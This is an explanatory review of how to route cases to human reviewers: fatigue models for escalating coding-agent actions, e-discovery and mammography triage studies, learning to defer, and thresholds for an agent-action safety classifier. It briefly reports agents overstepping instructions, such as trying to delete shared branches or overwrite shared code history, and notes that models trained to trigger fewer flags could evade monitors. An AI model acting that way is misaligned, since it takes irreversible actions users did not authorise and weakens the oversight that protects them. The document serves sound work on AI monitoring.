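So far, the only cost of sending people another case has been the time it takes from the others. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a second cost, which is that every review tires the reviewer and makes later reviews worse. A checker scores each action of a coding agent for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

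$$r(\ell) = \max(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C))$$

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far. If the checker escalates too little, dangerous actions go through without anyone seeing them. If it escalates too much, they reach an exhausted reviewer who approves them. Safety therefore rises with the escalation rate, up to a point, and then falls.

Turan ran this model on 125 agent actions, of which 42 were labelled safe and 83 as needing approval or blocking:

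| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if people review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model and has not been tested in a human study. Nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers, and the fall in safety follows directly from the assumption that they tire in this way. Even the safest rates in the table are very high. Turan deliberately filled the set with ambiguous and disguised actions that the checker struggles to sort, so the results can't justify sending people only a few per cent of cases.

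The labels are also uncertain because they are one author's judgements. Three AI personas (a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer) labelled the same actions with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but if they disagree as much as the personas did, the share of problems caught depends partly on whose definition of a problem the organisation adopts.

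How quickly reviewers' performance declines makes a large difference. Turan credits the idea of modelling fatigue to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system trained to divide image-classification work between an AI and a simulated person who warms up, peaks and then tires. The system outperformed methods that ignore fatigue. For comparison with real people, the paper uses an older study of radiologists, whose rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. Turan's simulated reviewer declines much faster, from 100% to 20% in 40 reviews.

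With the steep curve, leaving out one harmless action early on can increase the average number of dangerous actions caught by about 0.5, because the reviewer sees every dangerous action in the declining stretch one place earlier. With the radiologists' curve and the same 83 dangerous actions, the gain is at most 0.1, while leaving out a dangerous action reduces the average number caught by about 0.7. The checker would therefore have to leave out roughly seven harmless actions for every dangerous one before less review became safer. Approving prompts may be more tiring than reading mammograms, since Anthropic's testers did much worse late in long sessions, but nobody has measured the full curve for this kind of work.

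The order of review also matters. Under Turan's formula, adding a case to the end of the queue can't make earlier reviews worse, and even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action. If people could review the most suspicious cases first, escalating more would never reduce the number of dangerous actions they catch. Safety falls in the model because harmless actions come ahead of dangerous ones. Reviewers can avoid this by sorting transcripts they read after the fact, but they have to answer an agent's permission prompts in the order they arrive.

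### Dividing time between flagged and unflagged cases

Search theory, which studies how to divide effort among places where a lost object might be, offers a review team a better rule than reading only the flags or giving every case equal time. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the rule in terms of the rate of return, or how much another unit of effort in a place adds to the chance of finding the object. The searcher should always put the next unit where that rate is highest.

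In the example, a flagged case has a 14% chance of being a problem and an unflagged one about 0.2%, so the first minute on a flagged case is worth about 66 times as much. On the invented curve, after 16.7 minutes on a flagged case, another minute there is worth no more than the first minute on an unflagged one. Giving 575 flagged cases 16.7 minutes each takes 160 hours. If the team has less time than that, it does best by reading only flagged cases.

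The team should spread any time beyond 160 hours evenly over all 10,000 cases. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves that with an exponential curve like this one, extra effort should go evenly over the area already being searched. With 1,000 hours, each flagged case gets about 22 minutes and each of the others gets 5. The team then catches about 89 problems, compared with 74 for blanket review and 76 for targeted review. With 2,000 hours it catches 94, compared with 90 for blanket review.

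The 89 is probably optimistic. To catch the unflagged problems, reviewers would spend nearly 800 hours on a queue where only one case in 470 is a problem, and they would probably be much less alert there than the curve assumes. But the mixed policy would do worse than targeted review only if reviewers missed almost all of the 14 or so problems it is expected to catch among the unflagged cases.

If cases take time to understand, a brief look at every unflagged case may be useless. Suppose a team has 40 hours left after reading the flagged cases. If it divided that time among all 9,425 unflagged cases, each would get about 15 seconds, and with the two-minute minimum reviewers would catch nothing. The team could instead use the 40 hours to read about 440 randomly chosen cases properly. It would find only about 0.5 problems on average, but it would also begin to learn how much the checker misses.

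## Direct comparisons of targeted and exhaustive review

Two fields have tested targeted review on real cases. Lawyers compared it with reading every document, and breast-screening programmes compared it with having two radiologists read every scan. In the better studies, targeted review found about as many problems with much less work. There is less evidence that it finds more problems. In most of the studies, either nobody read every case or nobody skipped the unflagged ones.

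### Searching a company's emails

In American lawsuits, each side can ask the other for all its documents on a subject, and lawyers may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails to find them. The traditional method is to read everything. In technology-assisted review, people read a small share of the documents, and software uses their decisions to find or rank the others.

The best-known comparison is Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). It uses data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where researchers test search methods. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for everything on subjects such as document destruction or football betting.

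Grossman and Cormack used five searches by two teams, the search firm H5 and the University of Waterloo, where Cormack is a professor. Waterloo's reviewers found some documents with a search engine, trained a program on their decisions and then read the documents it ranked highest, spending about three seconds on each. They spent about 30 hours on each subject and read everything they submitted. H5 wrote many narrow search queries and checked samples of the results. Across the five searches, people read an average of 1.9% of the collection.

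Grossman and Cormack had to estimate how an exhaustive review would have performed, because nobody had read the whole collection by hand. They used labels that law students and professional reviewers had given to a sample of about 7,000 documents per subject so that TREC could grade the teams. Teams could appeal against any label, and a senior lawyer then decided. Both methods were scored against the labels as they stood after the appeals.

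| Subject | Manual reviewers | Sensitivity, targeted | Sensitivity, manual | Precision, targeted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Students | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Students | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
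| Football and betting | Professionals | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

Targeted review was far more precise, but the difference in average sensitivity wasn't statistically significant and came from only two subjects. On the other three, the manual reviewers found about as many relevant documents as targeted review did, or more.

The students' 5% precision on the first subject largely reflects how rare relevant documents were. The published rates imply that about 0.3% of the collection was relevant to that subject and that the students wrongly accepted about 4% of the rest. The professionals wrongly accepted less than 0.5% of the irrelevant documents on each of their three subjects. They seem to have demanded more evidence than the students, which may be partly why they missed so many relevant documents on two of them.

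### Weak reviewers and strong teams

In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) argue that the study compared the best software teams with a poor manual review. They are lawyers and consultants who use such software in almost all their own cases, so they don't object to it in general. They point out that many of the reviewers were student volunteers, and they cite the information scientist William Webber, who recalculated the manual results after replacing the judgements of reviewers who accepted unusually many or few documents. The results generally improved on every subject but one, and Webber took the variation between reviewers as a sign of poor quality control.

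Better supervision would probably have narrowed the gap, but inexperience doesn't explain the missed documents. The students found 76% and 80% of the relevant documents, while the two lowest figures, 25% and 37%, came from professional review firms. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe several odd patterns of behaviour even among experienced barristers working on a major Irish case. These patterns might have affected the outcome if nobody had controlled for them.

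The estimates may overstate how well manual review performs. Grossman and Cormack note that relevant documents were more common in the samples than in the full collection, and that people reading all 836,165 documents would probably have missed more of the relevant ones through boredom and fatigue.

The choice of teams is a more serious problem. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they thought those two were the most likely to show that targeted review can do better. They corrected their significance tests for this, but that doesn't make the two teams typical. Across all 24 searches that the teams submitted, average sensitivity was 41%, compared with 59% for the manual reviewers. The 41% slightly understates the teams' performance because it includes four searches on a subject for which TREC considered the final labels unreliable. On the five subjects in the table,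 the teams' 17 searches averaged 49%, and individual searches found from 3% to 87% of the relevant documents.

A lawyer who picked one of these methods without testing it would therefore probably have found fewer relevant documents than the manual reviewers did, though with much less work. The lawyer might not have noticed the shortfall. In an older study by Blair and Maron, which Grossman and Cormack describe, paralegals searched by keyword until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20%.

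Keeling and colleagues also object that people on the two teams corrected the software's mistakes, so the results don't show what software can do alone. This objection matters for replacing lawyers with software, but it doesn't apply to targeted review, which always includes people.

### Disagreement about what is relevant

The labels may also have favoured the teams. A team had no reason to appeal a wrong label that agreed with its own answer. Teams also submitted written arguments with their appeals, while the original reviewers took no part. TREC sampled only lightly from the documents that no team had picked, so nobody knows precisely how many relevant documents no team found. But some of the bias favoured the reviewers, since Grossman and Cormack found a few reviewers' mistakes that nobody had appealed, and these counted as correct.

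A review's measured sensitivity can depend more on which labels are treated as correct than on the review method. In a 2010 study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, two professional teams re-reviewed 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Grossman and Cormack calculate that the teams' sensitivity was 77% and 84% when measured against labels in which a senior lawyer had settled their disagreements, but 49% and 53% when measured against the original review. Two software-assisted services scored 46% and 53% against the original review, close to the teams' scores on the same measure.

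Grossman and Cormack argue that most of the misses in the TREC data were plain mistakes. They examined 211 relevant documents that a targeted search had found but professional reviewers had rejected. They judged 65% relevant beyond argument, including an email whose writer expected to be shredding until 11 a.m. The relevance of another 31% depended on the official guidelines. For example, the senior lawyer had ruled that automatic warnings about full mailboxes counted as being about document destruction, since they ask people to delete messages. Grossman and Cormack considered only the remaining 4% debatable.

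However, Webber and two colleagues concluded that judgements of relevance are inherently fuzzy and that human error doesn't fully explain the disagreements, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012). If they are right, the gap between the methods partly reflects how well each group understood one lawyer's view of what was relevant. The software teams could consult that lawyer for up to ten hours. The reviewers worked from written guidelines, though these were more detailed than anything the teams received.

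The documents that software misses may also be among the most important. Keeling and colleagues tested predictive software on documents that lawyers had used as trial exhibits, and report that it had difficulty identifying a substantial portion of them.

### An archivist who had read everything

Six years after their first study, Cormack and Grossman used a collection that one expert had read in full (*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, 2017). Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration as part of his job. More than two years later, he labelled a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his first answers. He then reviewed the 901 emails on which his two answers differed, and the study treated his final answers as correct. Because one expert made all the judgments,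 the doubts about students, appeals and differing ideas of relevance don't apply.

The targeted review was a simulation, however. A program ranked the emails, learned from Christman's original label on each one it selected, and stopped when further reading turned up few relevant ones. Where the program disagreed with the original label, the simulation used his second label. Averaged over three classification tasks, the targeted review would have had a sensitivity of 93% and a precision of 88%, compared with 95% and 83% for his full review. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. Christman would have read fewer than half as many emails.

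The saving varied a great deal between tasks. One task was to find emails that the state had to keep because of a legal hold. By Christman's original labels, these were 5% of the collection, and he would have needed to read only 10% of the emails. Another task was to find public records among the remaining emails. Public records made up 38%, and he would have needed to read 87%. Targeting saves little when people need to see a large share of the cases anyway.

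In a second simulation, the assessor rejected most of the relevant documents that targeted review missed. The simulation used 49 older search subjects and existing labels from professional assessors. The program showed an assessor 94% of the relevant documents, and the assessor accepted fewer than two-thirds of those, so their combined sensitivity was 55%. Sensitivity would have been 57% if the assessor had read all 567,528 documents. Because the labels were fixed, assessors couldn't become more accurate by spending longer on each document, so targeted review couldn't have found more relevant documents than full review.

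Cormack and Grossman then had a second assessor decide the cases where the program and the first assessor disagreed. This added only about 750 readings per subject and raised sensitivity to 64%, and total reading was still about 4% of that in a full review. Because the first assessor had seen most of the missing documents and rejected them, a second opinion on disputed flags was a better use of time here than reading more unflagged documents would have been.

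Language models can also filter a review queue before people see it. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) tested them on online comments. In simulated queues, a model that had to keep 95% of the rule-breaking comments could remove between 85% and 99% of the acceptable ones. Models that decided everything alone reached only 90% to 98% of the human moderators' accuracy, which is a reason to keep people in the process. The filtering figures don't show how well moderators would judge the remaining comments.

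### Giving some scans one reader instead of two

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether software could select which scans needed a second reader. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) describe the rules in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the software's marks on scans that scored 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without the software.

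In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan. Among the first 80,000 or so women, radiologists found 244 cancers in the group with the software and 203 in the control group. The software group required 44% fewer readings. Radiologists recalled a similar share of women for further tests in both groups (2.2% with the software and 2.0% in the control group).

A policy that finds more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily miss fewer, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore looked at interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last screening. Counting them shows what a policy missed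 without anyone rereading the scans.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI software. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but that is roughly 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that the software helped at the screening itself. epocrates reports that sensitivity with the software was significantly higher than the control group's 73.8%, and that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists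 correctly left alone, was 98.5% in both groups.

It isn't clear how much of this came from targeting. Lund University, where the trial was based, explains that the software both chose how many radiologists read each scan and marked suspicious areas. The marks could have helped radiologists find more cancers even if two radiologists had still read every scan.

### A further look at flagged scans

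*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, which added a targeted review to the usual two readings. The two radiologists couldn't see the software's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software had flagged her scans, reviewers looked at the scans again with the suspicious areas marked. They reviewed 1,345 women this way and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers found by ordinary reading.

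Exhaustive review by two specialists had therefore missed at least 9% of the known cancers, and flags led reviewers to them. Four of the 11 had gone to arbitration during routine reading, and the arbiters had let them pass. Reviewers spent less than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged scans and found three of the cancers in these short reviews. A flag may therefore help by showing people where to look, even if they don't spend much longer on the case. However, GEMINI had no group in which people reread unflagged scans, and any third reading, even without flags, might have found some of the 11 cancers.

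The study's workload savings come from simulations on the same women. In the version that saved the most work, a second radiologist would read a scan only if the first radiologist and the software disagreed. This would have reduced the workload by 44% and missed one of the 106 cancers. In a more cautious version, the software would replace the second radiologist only if it agreed with the first not to recall the woman. This would have reduced the workload by 37% and missed no cancers.

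With only 106 cancers, one miss is compatible with a true loss of up to about 5% of cancers. The simulations also assume that the first radiologist would be just as careful without a colleague to catch mistakes. De Vries and colleagues don't yet have three years of follow-up, so cancers that the radiologists and the software all missed don't count against any of the policies.

GEMINI's main proposal combines the cautious version with the extra look at flagged scans. It would have found 10.4% more cancers than ordinary double reading while reducing the workload by 19% to 31%, depending on how many people did each extra review. This is the strongest result here for moving attention towards flagged cases. Everyone would still get at least one human reading, and the time saved would come from skipping second readings of scans that both the first radiologist and the software had classed as normal.

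### When nobody reads the low-risk scans

Sossavi and colleagues pooled five studies in which software triaged scans. Triage found 2% more cancers than conventional reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% fewer to 7% more, and it reduced recalls by 11%. One of the five studies was MASAI. The other four, by Dahlblom, Yala, Lauritzen, Leibig and their respective colleagues, simulated triage on past scans and, unlike MASAI, let the software dismiss some scans without human review.

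| Study | Scans | Dismissed unread | Could the software also recall women by itself? | Cancers found, conventional reading | Cancers found, triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlblom | 14,772 | about 50% | No | 127 | 121 |
| Yala | 26,540 | 19% | No | 173 | 172 |
| Lauritzen | 114,421 | 63% | Yes | 791 | 779 |
| Leibig | 82,851 | 63% | Yes | 2,439 | 2,508 |

Triage found fewer cancers in three of the four simulations. The exception was Leibig's, in which the software could recall women with very suspicious scans without asking a radiologist, so it could find additional cancers as well as miss some. Dahlblom's and Yala's software could only dismiss scans. Simulations of that kind can never show a gain, because they reuse decisions that radiologists have already made and so can't capture any improvement from having more time for the remaining scans. The six cancers missed in one study and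 the one missed in the other therefore reflect only the harm of skipping scans.

The losses are small partly because researchers chose thresholds that would keep them small. Yala's team, for instance, set theirs low enough to keep every cancer that radiologists had found in a separate set of scans, which helps explain why triage lost only one cancer in 173. Sossavi and colleagues write that the detection results agree so closely because each triage study set its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. That is slightly overstated, since their own list shows that Dahlblom's team chose a threshold to exclude about half of the scans.

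A finding of "no loss" therefore partly reflects the chosen setting. Almost any checker can avoid losing problems if it flags enough cases, so the more informative result is how many cases it can dismiss at that setting. Yala's software could dismiss 19%. In the study of online comments, the 95% was also a requirement, and the result was the share of acceptable comments that the model could remove.

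A threshold that preserved detection on old cases also has to work on new ones. GEMINI's software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. Natural variation or a change to the mammography machines' software could explain the increase. The vendor had advised recalibrating the system first, but the researchers didn't have time. The extra flags mainly took up reviewers' time. Fewer flags would have reduced the workload and might have looked like an improvement until the interval cancers appeared.

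### From documents and scans to AI agents

For AI agents, a 2025 monitoring study by Kale and colleagues found that having people review only pre-flagged cases raised detection by about 15% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with having them review everything. Jarmak warns that this is a single comparison at one operating point. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the other two fields, which resemble agent oversight more closely in some respects than in others.

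| | Legal documents | Breast screening | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.3% to 3% in the TREC data, 5% to 38% in the archive | Roughly 0.5% to 1% | Usually unknown, probably much lower for serious problems |
| Source of truth | Expert judgement, often disputed | Medical tests and years of follow-up | Mostly judgement, unless visible harm occurs |
| Reviewers | Students, contract reviewers and specialists | Specialist radiologists | Anyone from a casual user to a safety researcher |
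| Do cases adapt to the checker? | Not in these studies | No | Possibly |

If serious problems are rarer among agents' actions than relevant emails were in the archive, a good checker should save at least as much reading. But rarity also makes it harder to tell whether the checker is good. Breast screening researchers could set thresholds using hundreds or thousands of known cancers, while Anthropic had only 52 real actions on which to measure its coding classifier's misses.

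An agent that exceeded its instructions may leave no obvious sign, so someone has to go back and judge the record, much as lawyers can check a sample of the documents they discarded. In medicine, by contrast, a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, and a screening programme can count it. Reviewers may also disagree when they judge an agent's record, as the AI personas did when they labelled actions for Turan's fatigue model.

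The assessors' tendency to reject relevant documents that the program showed them probably matters for overseeing agents too. Although they were professionals, they lost far more relevant documents than the program did. Anthropic's reviewers made the same kind of mistake when they dismissed correct flags about flawed training environments. MASAI's good results, however, depended on radiologists who were already skilled at reading scans, and a casual user of a coding agent may be much worse at judging a flagged command.

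The medical evidence is least useful for predicting what happens when problems change in ways that avoid detection. Tumours don't adapt to screening software, so a threshold based on last year's cancers should work fairly well on this year's if the equipment stays the same. People who post abuse online, however, can switch to coded language. In the moderation study, the model flagged a friendly-looking comment containing the number 88, a Nazi reference that a human moderator may have missed, but it overlooked a likely slur in another comment. An AI developer that trains its models to trigger fewer flags could similarly end up with problems that the checker doesn't recognise, and a threshold that once caught 95% of problems could then catch far fewer.

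## Which cases to flag, and how many

Targeted review only works if the flagged cases include most of the problems that matter. That depends on what the checker looks for and on how many flags people have time to read. In one experiment, the cases an AI was least sure about contained fewer than half of its mistakes. At Anthropic, people read roughly one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, so other software largely determines which flags they see.

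### Suspicious cases and uncertain cases

Many checkers give each case a score, which we can treat as the estimated chance that the case is a problem. The simplest policy is to flag every case that scores above a threshold, such as 70%. Another policy, called deferral, accepts the checker's verdict when the score is close to 0% or 100% and has people decide the cases in between.

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents where its agents went further than the user intended. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Suppose a checker gave this action a score of 45%. Deferral would send it to a person, but flagging only scores above 70% would let it through.

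Suppose an agent starts uploading a customer database to an unknown website, and the checker gives the action a score of 99%. Deferral sends people only the cases with uncertain scores, so nobody would review this one. That may be fine if the checker can block the upload. But if it only checks transcripts afterwards, somebody has to act on the result, and deferral would leave the cases most likely to be harmful unread. Whether people review the uncertain cases or the highest-scoring ones, they would miss a harmful action that scores 2%.

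The choice between the two policies matters most when problems are common, as in fact-checking. When problems are rare, almost every case scores close to zero, so a case that scores 45% may be among the week's most suspicious. A team that reviews cases from the highest score down will then reach the doubtful cases soon after the obvious ones.

A score of this kind doesn't measure how much harm the problem would do. A 2% chance that an agent is about to delete a production database deserves attention before a 60% chance that it will overwrite a scratch file. Claude Code's auto mode partly accounts for harm before its classifier runs. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. They also allow edits to files inside the project, which users can inspect and undo later. The classifier examines only the remaining actions. This saves time, but if an agent writes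 a security hole into the project's own code, the classifier never checks the edit and so can't flag it.

### When a person would do better

Computer scientists have studied one form of deferral as selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. With a lower threshold, the model answers more cases but gets more of them wrong. Selective prediction doesn't address who takes over the remaining cases or whether they would do any better.

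Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues developed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, brings that person into the calculation. The system should hand over case x when

$$e_M(x) - e_H(x) > c$$

Here e_M is the chance that the machine gets the case wrong, e_H is the chance that the person does, and c is the cost of the person's time, on the same scale. If some mistakes are worse than others, expected harm replaces the chance of error. With a fixed number of reviews, the team should rank cases by e_M − e_H and review those with the largest values first.

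Low confidence on the machine's part makes e_M large, but the rule also requires e_H to be smaller. The following figures are invented:

| Case | Chance the checker is right | Chance a person is right | If people get all cases below 62% confidence | If the case goes to whoever is likelier to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A postgraduate chemistry question | 55% | 40% | Person | Checker |
| A claim about a local election | 55% | 75% | Person | Person |
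| Deleting a branch the user may still want | 85% | 98% | Checker | Person |

Handing the chemistry question to a person makes the result worse and uses up their time, because the question is hard for everyone. Handing over the decision about the branch helps, even though the checker has fairly good grounds for its verdict, because the user knows which branches they still need.

The mistakes of auto mode's classifier suggest that the branch example is realistic. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier let through and found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Users know what they meant by "clean up", so they can judge such cases better than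 the classifier can, but the classifier's confidence may not reflect this.

Estimating e_H is difficult because nobody can observe the chance that a person would get one particular case wrong. The team has to collect people's answers on many similar cases, including ones that the checker would normally keep. The estimates also go out of date. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, criticise standard versions of learning to defer for treating the person's ability as fixed, when it can change with practice or with help from the AI. Many teams therefore use only the checker's confidence and hope that people do better than the checker on cases where its confidence is low.

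### A test on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this works for fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences that skilled raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate, all taken from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

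The researchers also paid 475 people from an online panel to check the sentences without seeing the AI's work. They had screened these people for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual checkers were right 75.1% of the time, the majority verdict (from an average of 5.5 people per sentence) 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or less on 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638 gave an accuracy of 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. The low-confidence sentences were harder for people too, but their accuracy dropped less than the AI's. The published figures imply that human accuracy fell from about 82% on the other sentences to 71% on these, while the AI's fell from about 92% to 60.5%.

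The gain of 1.6 percentage points is about 30 more correct verdicts. At the speed the raters worked, collecting 5.5 opinions on each of 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. That would be a lot of work to correct the date of a film, but not to correct a drug dose.

The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on that exact threshold. The researchers also calculated the effect of routing afterwards, from ratings people had given to all 1,918 sentences in one pool. Nobody had told the raters that some sentences were difficult, so they might do better or worse with a queue of only difficult ones.

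The 280 sentences sent to people contained fewer than half of the AI's mistakes, about 111 out of about 236. The AI was confident and wrong on the other 125. The flags were still useful, since the flagged 15% of sentences contained 47% of the mistakes. But even perfect human raters would have raised the whole system's accuracy only to about 93.5%, because they would never have seen the other mistakes.

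### A test on more varied questions

The next test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), was much less successful. It used 1,586 questions from eight existing test sets, covering long reading passages, factual research, graduate-level science and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. More than 420 people from an online panel also answered, three to five per question. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and reported results for the other 952.

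| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the results | 1,918 sentences | 952 questions |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| With routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 28.4% |

Routing added 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. The last two rows show why sending people the least certain cases didn't work. The AI did poorly on those questions, but people without help did even worse, like the person with the chemistry question.

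On 8.9% of the questions, about 85 of them, people were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect routing system would have sent people exactly those questions and raised accuracy to nearly 78%. But the AI's confidence didn't identify those questions. Xu and colleagues report that its confidence was distributed similarly over correct and incorrect answers. The AI did much worse on its least confident answers than overall, but people may get those questions wrong too.

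The researchers also tried methods that compare the AI's confidence with the person's, which is closer to learning to defer. These methods don't save the person any time, because the person has to answer a question before the system can determine how confident they are.

These results may understate how much expert reviewers can contribute. Members of an online panel have little to add on graduate physics, and they got only 12.5% right on one set of exam questions in the study. The human majority beat the AI on just one of the eight sets, a deception test with 60 questions in the results, and only by a single question. A specialist reviewing work in their own field might know much that the AI doesn't. However, the AI was weak by late 2026 standards, and a stronger model would leave fewer mistakes for anyone to correct.

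Jain and colleagues' fact-checker based its confidence on agreement among 50 runs, and this matched its accuracy fairly well. The human raters were only 7 points behind the AI, compared with 19 points in the later study, and they could look things up online. So routing by confidence seems reasonable when people are nearly as good as the machine and make different mistakes. An organisation can check whether both conditions hold by having people judge a few hundred cases from across the whole range of confidence before deciding which to send them.

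### Where to set the threshold

A checker that looks for harmful cases still needs a threshold for flagging them. A lower threshold catches more problems, but it also produces more false flags and gives reviewers more to read.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, the 2024 Google study that also simulated queues of online comments, includes an early test of this on a live queue. In a 30-day pilot, a language model scored 2,700 items that users had reported. People still judged every item, so the researchers could work out what the model would have removed from the queue. At a threshold that kept 95.1% of the rule-breaking items, it would have reduced the queue by 41.5%.

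Google's raters find that about 90% of such reports are mistaken. If that held for the sample, the filter would have cut the queue from 2,700 items to about 1,580, but it would also have removed about 13 of the 270 real violations. Violations would have risen from 10% of the queue to only 16%. The filter would have removed about 46% of the acceptable items, compared with 85% to 99% in the simulated queues at a similar sensitivity. The live task was harder because the model had to apply more than 20 policies at once, in a simplified form. User-reported items probably also look worse, on average, than ordinary comments. A modern model should do better, but a real queue can still shrink much less than a simulation on a tidy dataset suggests.

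Anthropic's classifier for agents' actions avoids part of the trade-off by using two thresholds in a row. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false flags, which lowers the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also loses about 11% of the correct flags, which raises the share of missed dangers from 6.6% to 17%. The quick first stage saves computing time because the classifier doesn't have to reason slowly about every action.

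The 17% miss rate comes from real cases where agents overreached. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a system, the two stages together missed 5.7%. Anthropic describes the 17% as the honest number, and the gap is a reason for caution about any sensitivity that a developer has measured only on problems it made up.

### Dangers that are one in ten thousand

Whether a false-positive rate of 0.4% is low depends on how rare the problems are. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of which are dangerous, and people have to review every action the classifier flags. (In auto mode, the flags mostly go back to the agent.) The full pipeline would flag 83 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so one flag in 49 would be correct. The first stage alone would flag about 93 dangerous actions and 85,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 900 would be correct.

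The full pipeline's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless action flagged in every 12,000, for half of its flags to be correct. Anthropic measured the rate on 10,000 actions. A classifier that met the target would produce about one false flag in a test of that size, so the company would need a much larger test to confirm the result.

A checker with low precision may still be worth using. Reading 4,083 flags at five minutes each takes about 340 hours and would find 83 dangerous actions. Without the checker, reviewers could read about 4,000 random actions in the same time and would probably find none. With the checker, however, they would have to stay alert through an average of 48 false flags for every real one.

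### More flags than people can read

If people can't read all the flags, the checker's sensitivity is no longer enough to predict how many problems they will see. The table uses the same million actions and assumes people read a random sample of the flags.

| Actions people can read | Dangerous actions among them, no checker | First stage's flags | Full pipeline's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
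| 4,000 | 0.4 | 4 | 81 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 22 | 83 |
| 85,000 | 8.5 | 93 | 83 |

If reviewers have time to check 1,000 actions, they would see about 18 times as many dangerous ones from the full pipeline as from the first stage, even though the full pipeline misses more of them. The first stage's higher sensitivity helps only if reviewers can read more than about 75,000 actions. Choosing the most sensitive checker can therefore make a team much less safe if it has too few reviewers.

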